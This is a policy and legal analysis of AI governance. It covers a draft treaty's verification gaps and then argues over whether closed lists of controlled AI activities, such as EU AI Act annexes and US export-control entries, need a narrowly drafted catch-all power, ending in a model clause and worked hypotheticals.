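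The draft also gives the two most important members a way to avoid inspection. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and the draft does not exclude the country under suspicion from the vote. China could block a visit to Shenzhen, and the United States could block one to Virginia. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one. The draft relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other, which could produce well-founded suspicions that neither side can prove.

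Their defence of open terms rests on the gains in training efficiency described earlier, which they put at threefold a year. Without limits on research, the time until an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP matches what 10^24 achieves today is

t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty that limits only computing would last only a few years before it had to cover ordinary people's computers. A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing needed by about a factor of seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

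Banning the research could provide much more time. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, four years of progress would take about 42 years even at the higher figure. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are shaky, especially if AI systems take over the research, since the threat of prison would not deter them.

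The arithmetic is a good argument for restricting research but a weaker one for using open-ended terms to do it. The draft contains a better device, a whitelist of techniques. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may use only methods on the list, so inspectors do not have to decide whether a method brings superintelligence closer. A laboratory that secretly found a new method could not use it on any large, monitored cluster without showing the code to inspectors. Scher rates such reviews among the most valuable of the 28 measures in the verification paper, together with whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

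A whitelist cannot be enforced at a data centre that inspectors have not found, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It would also hold back harmless new methods until an official approved them. Some measures for finding hidden research, such as monitoring scientists' computers and interviewing them about their work, would help a government that wanted to suppress dissent. Scher acknowledges that risk and is unsure how easy verification would be.

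The greatest danger in the draft is that its vaguest article can trigger its strongest remedy. Article XII lists restricted research among the violations that can justify Protective Actions. The country that acts judges the evidence first, and the Executive Council reviews the case afterwards. A dispute over whether an algorithm is "significantly" better could thus become a reason for a cyberattack. Drafters could keep the broad words as grounds for questions and inspections, and allow force only over training runs, chips and methods that the technical body had already named. This would delay action against a state with an unnamed method, but the director-general could use the emergency power to add the method to the list the same day.

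## Whether closed lists need a catch-all power

A legislature that has written a closed list of AI activities still has to decide whether to give an authority power over activities the list omits. The argument for such a power has five premises:

1. Dangerous activities will arise that no list names.
2. Some of them will matter as much as the named ones.
3. Nobody can amend the list in time.
4. A catch-all power would reach these activities.
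5. The costs of the power are bearable.

The argument depends on all five premises. If an agency can amend a list in three weeks, for example, a catch-all is much less necessary, even if the other four premises are true.

### Activities that no list names

New activities will certainly arise, but many of the gaps in existing rules were foreseeable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was advising companies about rented computing in 2009. New York's legislature wrote distillation into a bill in 2025, and entry 4E091 also counted it. Drafters elsewhere could have named both rented computing and distillation, so these gaps are mainly a reason to write better lists.

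Drafters fail to anticipate some changes. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a threshold based on training compute. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering, and compute used after training began to matter much more.

Companies also deliberately design products that fall outside a list. In October 2022 BIS listed chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the listed A100 but exchanged data more slowly. MeriTalk, summarising a review by the audit agency GAO, reports that companies redesigned semiconductors to continue exporting. This was legal, and drafters should expect it wherever a list sets a numerical limit on a valuable product.

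In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to find "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed new controls, and little had happened a year and a half later. An article in China Business Review suggests that the category might be close to empty. The article predates frontier models, but it is still a reason not to assume that every list has serious omissions.

### Whether the omissions matter

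Legislators usually list the most dangerous activities first, so the ones they leave out are, on average, less important at the start. Those omissions can become more important once the list takes effect, because customers switch to whatever remains legal. DeepSeek, for example, substituted an unlisted chip for a listed one when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, another Nvidia design that stayed outside the 2022 limits.

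For AI models, the best measure of an activity's importance is what the recipient keeps after the supplier withdraws. Someone who receives the weights keeps the whole model. A developer that trains on another model's answers keeps part of that model's ability, and a customer who rents access keeps only the answers. Merging two models that the same company already holds gives nobody else anything. Some activities missing from a closed list therefore matter as much as the listed ones, but only if they permanently transfer a serious ability.

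### How quickly lists can change

#### The EU's delegated powers

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. The Commission can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is much quicker than passing a new law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more.

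However, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas that Annex III already names, including education, employment and law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could not add AI that conducts AI research, because no listed area covers it. The EU has also postponed the duties attached to Annex III until 2 December 2027, so a use added now would carry no new duties until then.

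The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models in the same way. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. If officials started work as soon as the figure became outdated, they could probably replace it in six months to a year.

#### The ban on "nudification" apps

Article 5 of the Act is a closed list of prohibited practices, and the Commission cannot add to it alone. Its first new entries therefore needed a full legislative procedure, which took these steps:

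- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).
- Early 2026: sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok cause the outrage that Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links to the ban.
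- March 2026: members of the European Parliament propose adding the ban to the package, as European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records.
- 7 May 2026: negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reach the agreement that European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announces.
- 8 July 2026: the two institutions sign the final text.
- 27 July 2026: the amendments enter into force, three days after publication.
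- 2 December 2026: the ban starts to apply.

The ban began to apply between eight and nine months after the first proposal to include it in the package, and just over a year after the package started. More than four months of that time was a grace period after the law entered into force, which legislators could have shortened.

This is close to the best a legislature can do. The package was already in progress when the scandal broke, the harm was visible to everyone, and few people wanted to defend the apps. By contrast, a method of spreading hacking ability might be known only from classified tests, and large companies might oppose a ban on it.

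The new entries also contain some open wording. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Because what counts as "reasonable" can change as technology improves, the entry should need fewer amendments than a list of forbidden techniques.

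#### The 0Y521 category

In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. The Commerce Department can put an item there if the Defense and State Departments agree that it may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada (BIS 2012). The item loses this status after a year unless BIS extends the status or moves the item to a permanent entry.

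The Bureau of Industry and Security first used the category for AI in January 2020. Its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers programs for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite and aerial images. An official signed the rule on 17 December 2019, and it took effect 20 days later, with public comments to follow.

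An entry written in a hurry can be too easy to avoid and still affect the wrong companies. The entry for geospatial imagery software covered only software with four specific features, including a graphical interface that lets the user pick out objects. A developer could probably have avoided it by replacing the interface with typed commands. Even so, Braverman and Wong (2020) warned in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the entry covered some software for autonomous vehicles.

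The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend a temporary entry for two further years if the United States has asked other countries to adopt the same control. The United States proposed one such control to the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) says the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control twice, to 6 January 2023.

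The June 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still shows that expiry date and no later extension, so the control appears to have lapsed, but the entry remains in the printed table. An Institute for Law & AI memo that mentions events of 2024 described the software as currently restricted. Expiry dates limit officials' power only if people can easily see that a control has ended.

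The category worked better for lithium targets, which reactors use to make tritium for nuclear weapons. BIS listed them temporarily in August 2016, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the American proposal in June 2017. BIS's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) gave them a permanent entry in April 2018. The table's amendment history shows no extension when the first year ended in August 2017. Under its own terms, the temporary control may have lapsed for eight months, although BIS later wrote as if it had continued.

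#### Interim controls

Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the June letter to Anthropic cited, allows quick interim controls on a technology once several departments have completed a process for identifying it. Under the U.S. Code, the departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States and whether the controls would work.

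Almost three years after the law passed, Rafaelof's *Unfinished Business* (2021) found a "significant delay" in drawing up the list of technologies. The delay was partly due to the wording. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS found that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" had sometimes delayed controls, although the law treats both the same way. BIS stopped sorting them in May 2022. A lack of staff may also have contributed. The part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work had grown considerably, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

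The June letter skipped the identification process, which made it fast but left its legal basis doubtful.

#### Comparing the delays

The table lists these changes with three others. The last column again assumes that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months.

| Change to a list | Start and end of the count | Time | Compute then needed for what took 10^26 FLOP at the start |
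|---|---|---|---|
| Geospatial software in 0Y521 | Signature to effect | 20 days | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Wassenaar decisions of December 2021, first US rule | Decision to US rule | 8 months | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| EU nudification ban | First proposal of the ban to application | 8 to 9 months | about 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips redesigned to avoid the 2022 limits | First rule to revised rule | 12 months | 3.5 × 10^25 |
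| Wassenaar decisions of December 2019 | Decision to US rule | 15 months | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Permanent entry for tritium targets | Temporary to permanent entry | 20 months | 1.8 × 10^25 |

The 20 days exclude the time departments spent agreeing on the geospatial rule, so the real delay was longer. The 15-month figure comes from the Federal Register (2021). For the later Wassenaar decisions, National Law Review notes that the American rule covered more technologies than the group had agreed to, so BIS was adding to its list on its own initiative.

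Chinese and open-weight models have recently trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, so an amendment that takes nine months may arrive after an equally capable model exists elsewhere. The claim that lists change too slowly is usually correct for activities that need new legislation, but it is much weaker where one agency can add an entry itself.

Even a quick procedure has no effect if officials do not use it. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials with that view would be unlikely to use a catch-all more often.

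### What a catch-all would add

The benefit of a catch-all is the harm it prevents while the list is out of date. A rough formula is

B = h × r × (T − t)

where h is the harm per month from an unlisted activity, r the share of it that the power can reach, T the months needed to amend the list and t the months needed to issue a notice. Suppose h is 10 units, r is 0.3 and t is half a month. If an amendment takes nine months, the catch-all prevents 25.5 units of harm. If it takes one month, the catch-all prevents 1.5. Making the list easier to amend removes most of the need for the broader power.

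The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily. But a single transfer of weights can do all its harm on the first day, in which case a notice helps only if the authority learns of the plan beforehand. According to Mayer Brown, officials heard in June of the problem with Anthropic's safeguards because another company raised it. An authority that expects to use a catch-all needs such informants, or rules that require companies to report their plans.

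The value of r is probably low for many routes because of the gaps in jurisdiction and detection described earlier. The catch-all power is most useful against a known domestic company that is about to do something new.

BIS could have used its catch-all power to control Nvidia's redesigned chips sooner. It knew the seller and the product and could have sent Nvidia another letter, as it had in August 2022, but it left the A800 outside its controls until it revised the general rule a year later. There may have been good commercial or diplomatic reasons for the delay.

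### What the power costs

#### Fair notice and vagueness

A company should be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes it. A ban on "any activity that poses a risk" would fail that test, as did the sentencing clause the US Supreme Court struck down in 2015.

Defenders of catch-alls reply that, under some of them, people receive a notice of which activity now needs a licence and break the law only by continuing. Other catch-alls apply only to people who know of a forbidden use. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), on a law that bans drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, holding that the need to prove knowledge reduces any problem of vagueness.

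Closed lists can also fail to give fair notice. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of Doni Pulungan, an Indonesian who had tried to export American riflescopes without a licence. Officials had decided that a control list covered the scopes, but had not published the decision or their reasons. Fair notice therefore depends heavily on whether officials publish specific decisions, under both closed and open-ended controls.

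#### Delegation of power

Critics also object that elected legislators, not officials, should decide what is illegal. In the United States, Congress may delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court applied that test again in 2025 and upheld a fee that telephone companies pay to subsidise services. After the tariff ruling, however, a court might reject a claim that vague words let an official require licences across an entire industry.

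The best precedent for a narrow catch-all is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Drug makers had been avoiding the list of banned substances by making small chemical changes, and permanently adding a drug to the list took six months to a year. Congress let the Attorney General ban a new drug for one year when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, after considering specified factors and giving 30 days' notice. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power, even though violating a temporary order could send someone to prison, and noted that a defendant could challenge the order at trial.

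Similarly, EU legislators may let the Commission amend only the non-essential parts of a law, which explains why the Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III of the AI Act but not a prohibited practice to Article 5.

#### Research and trade

Companies that do not know which activities an authority will regulate next may avoid harmless ones. According to MeriTalk, some chip companies stopped doing business with partners that might not have complied with the rules. Some of those partners were probably innocent, and figures on refused licences do not include their lost orders.

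That evidence comes from controls on listed chips, so it does not show that a catch-all is more burdensome than a list. A broad entry for "advanced AI software" could discourage more research than a catch-all limited to named companies. Still, a company can plan for a published entry, however strict, but not for a notice it has not received. The burden would probably be heaviest for small firms and universities, which have fewer lawyers and less access to officials.

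#### Selective use

An official with the power to name a single company can use it to punish that company. The evidence for this comes from the use of a different power against Anthropic, which the June order also targeted. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred federal agencies and defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic after it refused to drop contract terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

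The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that this was unlawful retaliation for criticising the government. The official justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or change its model during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, and the court found that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if officials had given it notice and a chance to respond.

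On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, upholding a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and they rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. A company cannot be confident that a court will protect it from selective use, especially where officials cite national security.

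Selective use is also a concern with export letters. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Just Security notes that such letters often precede public restrictions. A private letter may therefore be fair as a first step, but it becomes less fair the longer no public restriction follows.

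Of the four objections, this is the hardest to answer by drafting the scope more carefully, since officials can still use a narrow power against a single critic. A duty to treat similar companies alike would help, because officials would have to explain in writing why they sent no notice to a competitor with the same product.

### The case for strict liability instead

A legislature could leave out the catch-all and enforce a closed list through strict liability, under which a company pays a penalty for an unlicensed export whether or not it knew it needed a licence. American export law already allows civil penalties on this basis, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in a 1993 case about Iran Air.

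Strict liability can deter more than a broad power that officials rarely use. Suppose a company would gain $20 million from a forbidden sale, the penalty is $100 million and the government would detect the sale 40 per cent of the time. On a closed list with strict liability, the expected penalty is

0.4 × $100 million = $40 million,

so the company has good reason to obey. If prosecutors must also prove that it knew of a forbidden use, and succeed in one case out of five, the expected penalty falls to $8 million. Under a catch-all that applies only after a notice, the expected penalty for the first sale is zero.

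This is a strong argument for enforcing the list strictly, but strict enforcement does not reach activities that the list omits, for which the penalty is also zero. A legislature can combine strict enforcement with a catch-all power. The two compete mainly for staff, and an agency with about as many people writing rules and reviewing licences as it had in 2013 could easily neglect routine enforcement while it investigates unusual cases.

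Liability for harm could cover activities that no official has listed, unlike liability for breaking a licensing rule. The Institute for Law & AI proposes strict liability for some harms from AI, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks. A developer would then have a reason to worry about any method of spreading its model. But an attack may come years later from an anonymous user, which makes the source hard to prove, and a developer that goes bankrupt could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

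Officials can also influence companies with a power they seldom use, as Kessler implied after the June order. The threat of its use may encourage cooperation, but it also discourages lawful conduct, because nobody knows exactly what would lead to the next letter.

### A model clause

The evidence supports a catch-all that covers what the list omits until the authority can amend it. The following clause is one way to write it, where a "covered model" is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

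1. No person may, without a licence, train a covered model, send its weights to a foreign person, publish its weights, or give a person in a country named in the annex the use of it over a network. Civil liability does not depend on knowledge.
2. A "lasting transfer" gives a foreign person an ability that only covered models have, or the direct means to build it, in a form that the supplier cannot later withdraw. Publishing research or source code is not a lasting transfer.
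3. The authority may add a kind of lasting transfer to paragraph 1 by regulation, after 30 days for public comment.
4. The authority may require a licence for an unlisted lasting transfer by written notice to a named person, if serious harm is likely before a regulation could take effect and no narrower measure or other law would prevent it.
5. The notice must describe the activity, the evidence and what the recipient can do to have it lifted. The authority must send the same notice to anyone else it knows to be doing the same thing, or explain why not. It must publish the notice within seven days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
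6. The recipient may reply within five days, and the authority must answer within five more. If there is time, this happens before the notice takes effect.
7. A notice expires after 90 days. The authority may renew it once, for 90 days, if it has proposed a regulation under paragraph 3. It may not issue another notice on the same facts.
8. The recipient, or a customer who loses service, may ask a court of appeals to review the notice within 60 days. The court may award direct losses, up to a fixed limit, if the notice had no legal basis.

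No one can violate paragraph 4 before receiving a notice, which answers most of the objection about fair notice. The definition in paragraph 2 supplies the principle that a delegation needs. Paragraph 6 resembles a requirement that the appeals court in Washington set out in August 2026, in a case brought by the Chinese sensor company Hesai. Under that requirement, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels a company a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

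Congress has already set a 60-day limit for court review in the supply-chain statute under which Anthropic sued in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Governments often withdraw a control and then argue that no dispute remains, as the State Department did in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a case about computer files for printing guns. American courts generally cannot rule once a dispute has ended, but the right to claim money for losses would give them a dispute to decide.

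#### A data set made for copying a model

Suppose an American company advertises 50 billion tokens of worked answers from its covered model, written as training data for other models, and a foreign firm orders a copy. Paragraph 1 does not apply, because the firm receives neither the weights nor the use of the model.

Training an open model with 30 billion active weights on this text takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) = 9 × 10^21 FLOP,

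or a little over eight hours on the 757 H100 chips in the earlier example. An amendment next year, or even next week, would come too late. But the authority has seen the advertisement, and it can buy a sample, train a test model and measure the result within days. If the test model gains an ability that only covered models have, the authority can send a notice before delivery and propose a regulation covering similar data sets. If the gain is small, it cannot act, and the sale goes ahead.

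Because the authority has a duty to treat companies alike, it would also have to test any similar data that competitors sell under another name.

#### A hosted model whose safeguards fail

Researchers find a way to make a covered model write working attacks on common software. The developer hosts the model for customers in a hundred countries. Most are outside the annex, so it can serve them without a licence.

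The authority would like to stop all foreign access at once, as the government did in June. Paragraph 4 does not allow this, because the developer can close an account, so access alone is not a lasting transfer. But the developer cannot take back a working attack program, so the authority could require a licence for answers that contain one, provided that models outside the law cannot already write such programs.

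The developer would have to block those answers or, if it could not, suspend the features that produce them. If its filter failed completely, the notice might still force it to shut down the service abroad. But the authority would have to show that failure with test results, say what repair would be enough, and send the same notice to any competitor with the same weakness. A legislature that finds this too slow should add hosting with inadequate safeguards to paragraph 1, where every developer can read it.

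#### A program that makes a weaker model stronger

A small firm in Ohio writes a program that runs 1,000 copies of an open-weight model and has them check one another's work. The model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it is not covered. With the program, the model finds software flaws as well as a covered model does. The firm plans to publish the program's source code.

The program may be as dangerous as a covered model's weights, and nobody could recall it after publication. The clause still does not apply, because paragraph 2 excludes published source code. The authority could send a notice if the firm instead sold the program privately to a foreign buyer. This result is awkward, because publication would spread the program much further than a private sale.

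Removing the exclusion would not help much in the United States, because an order against publishing code would be a prior restraint on speech, which courts allow only in extreme cases. Removing it would also let officials stop ordinary research whenever they thought the results might be useful to an attacker. The authority could ask the firm to wait while software companies fix the flaws the program finds, but the firm would be free to refuse.
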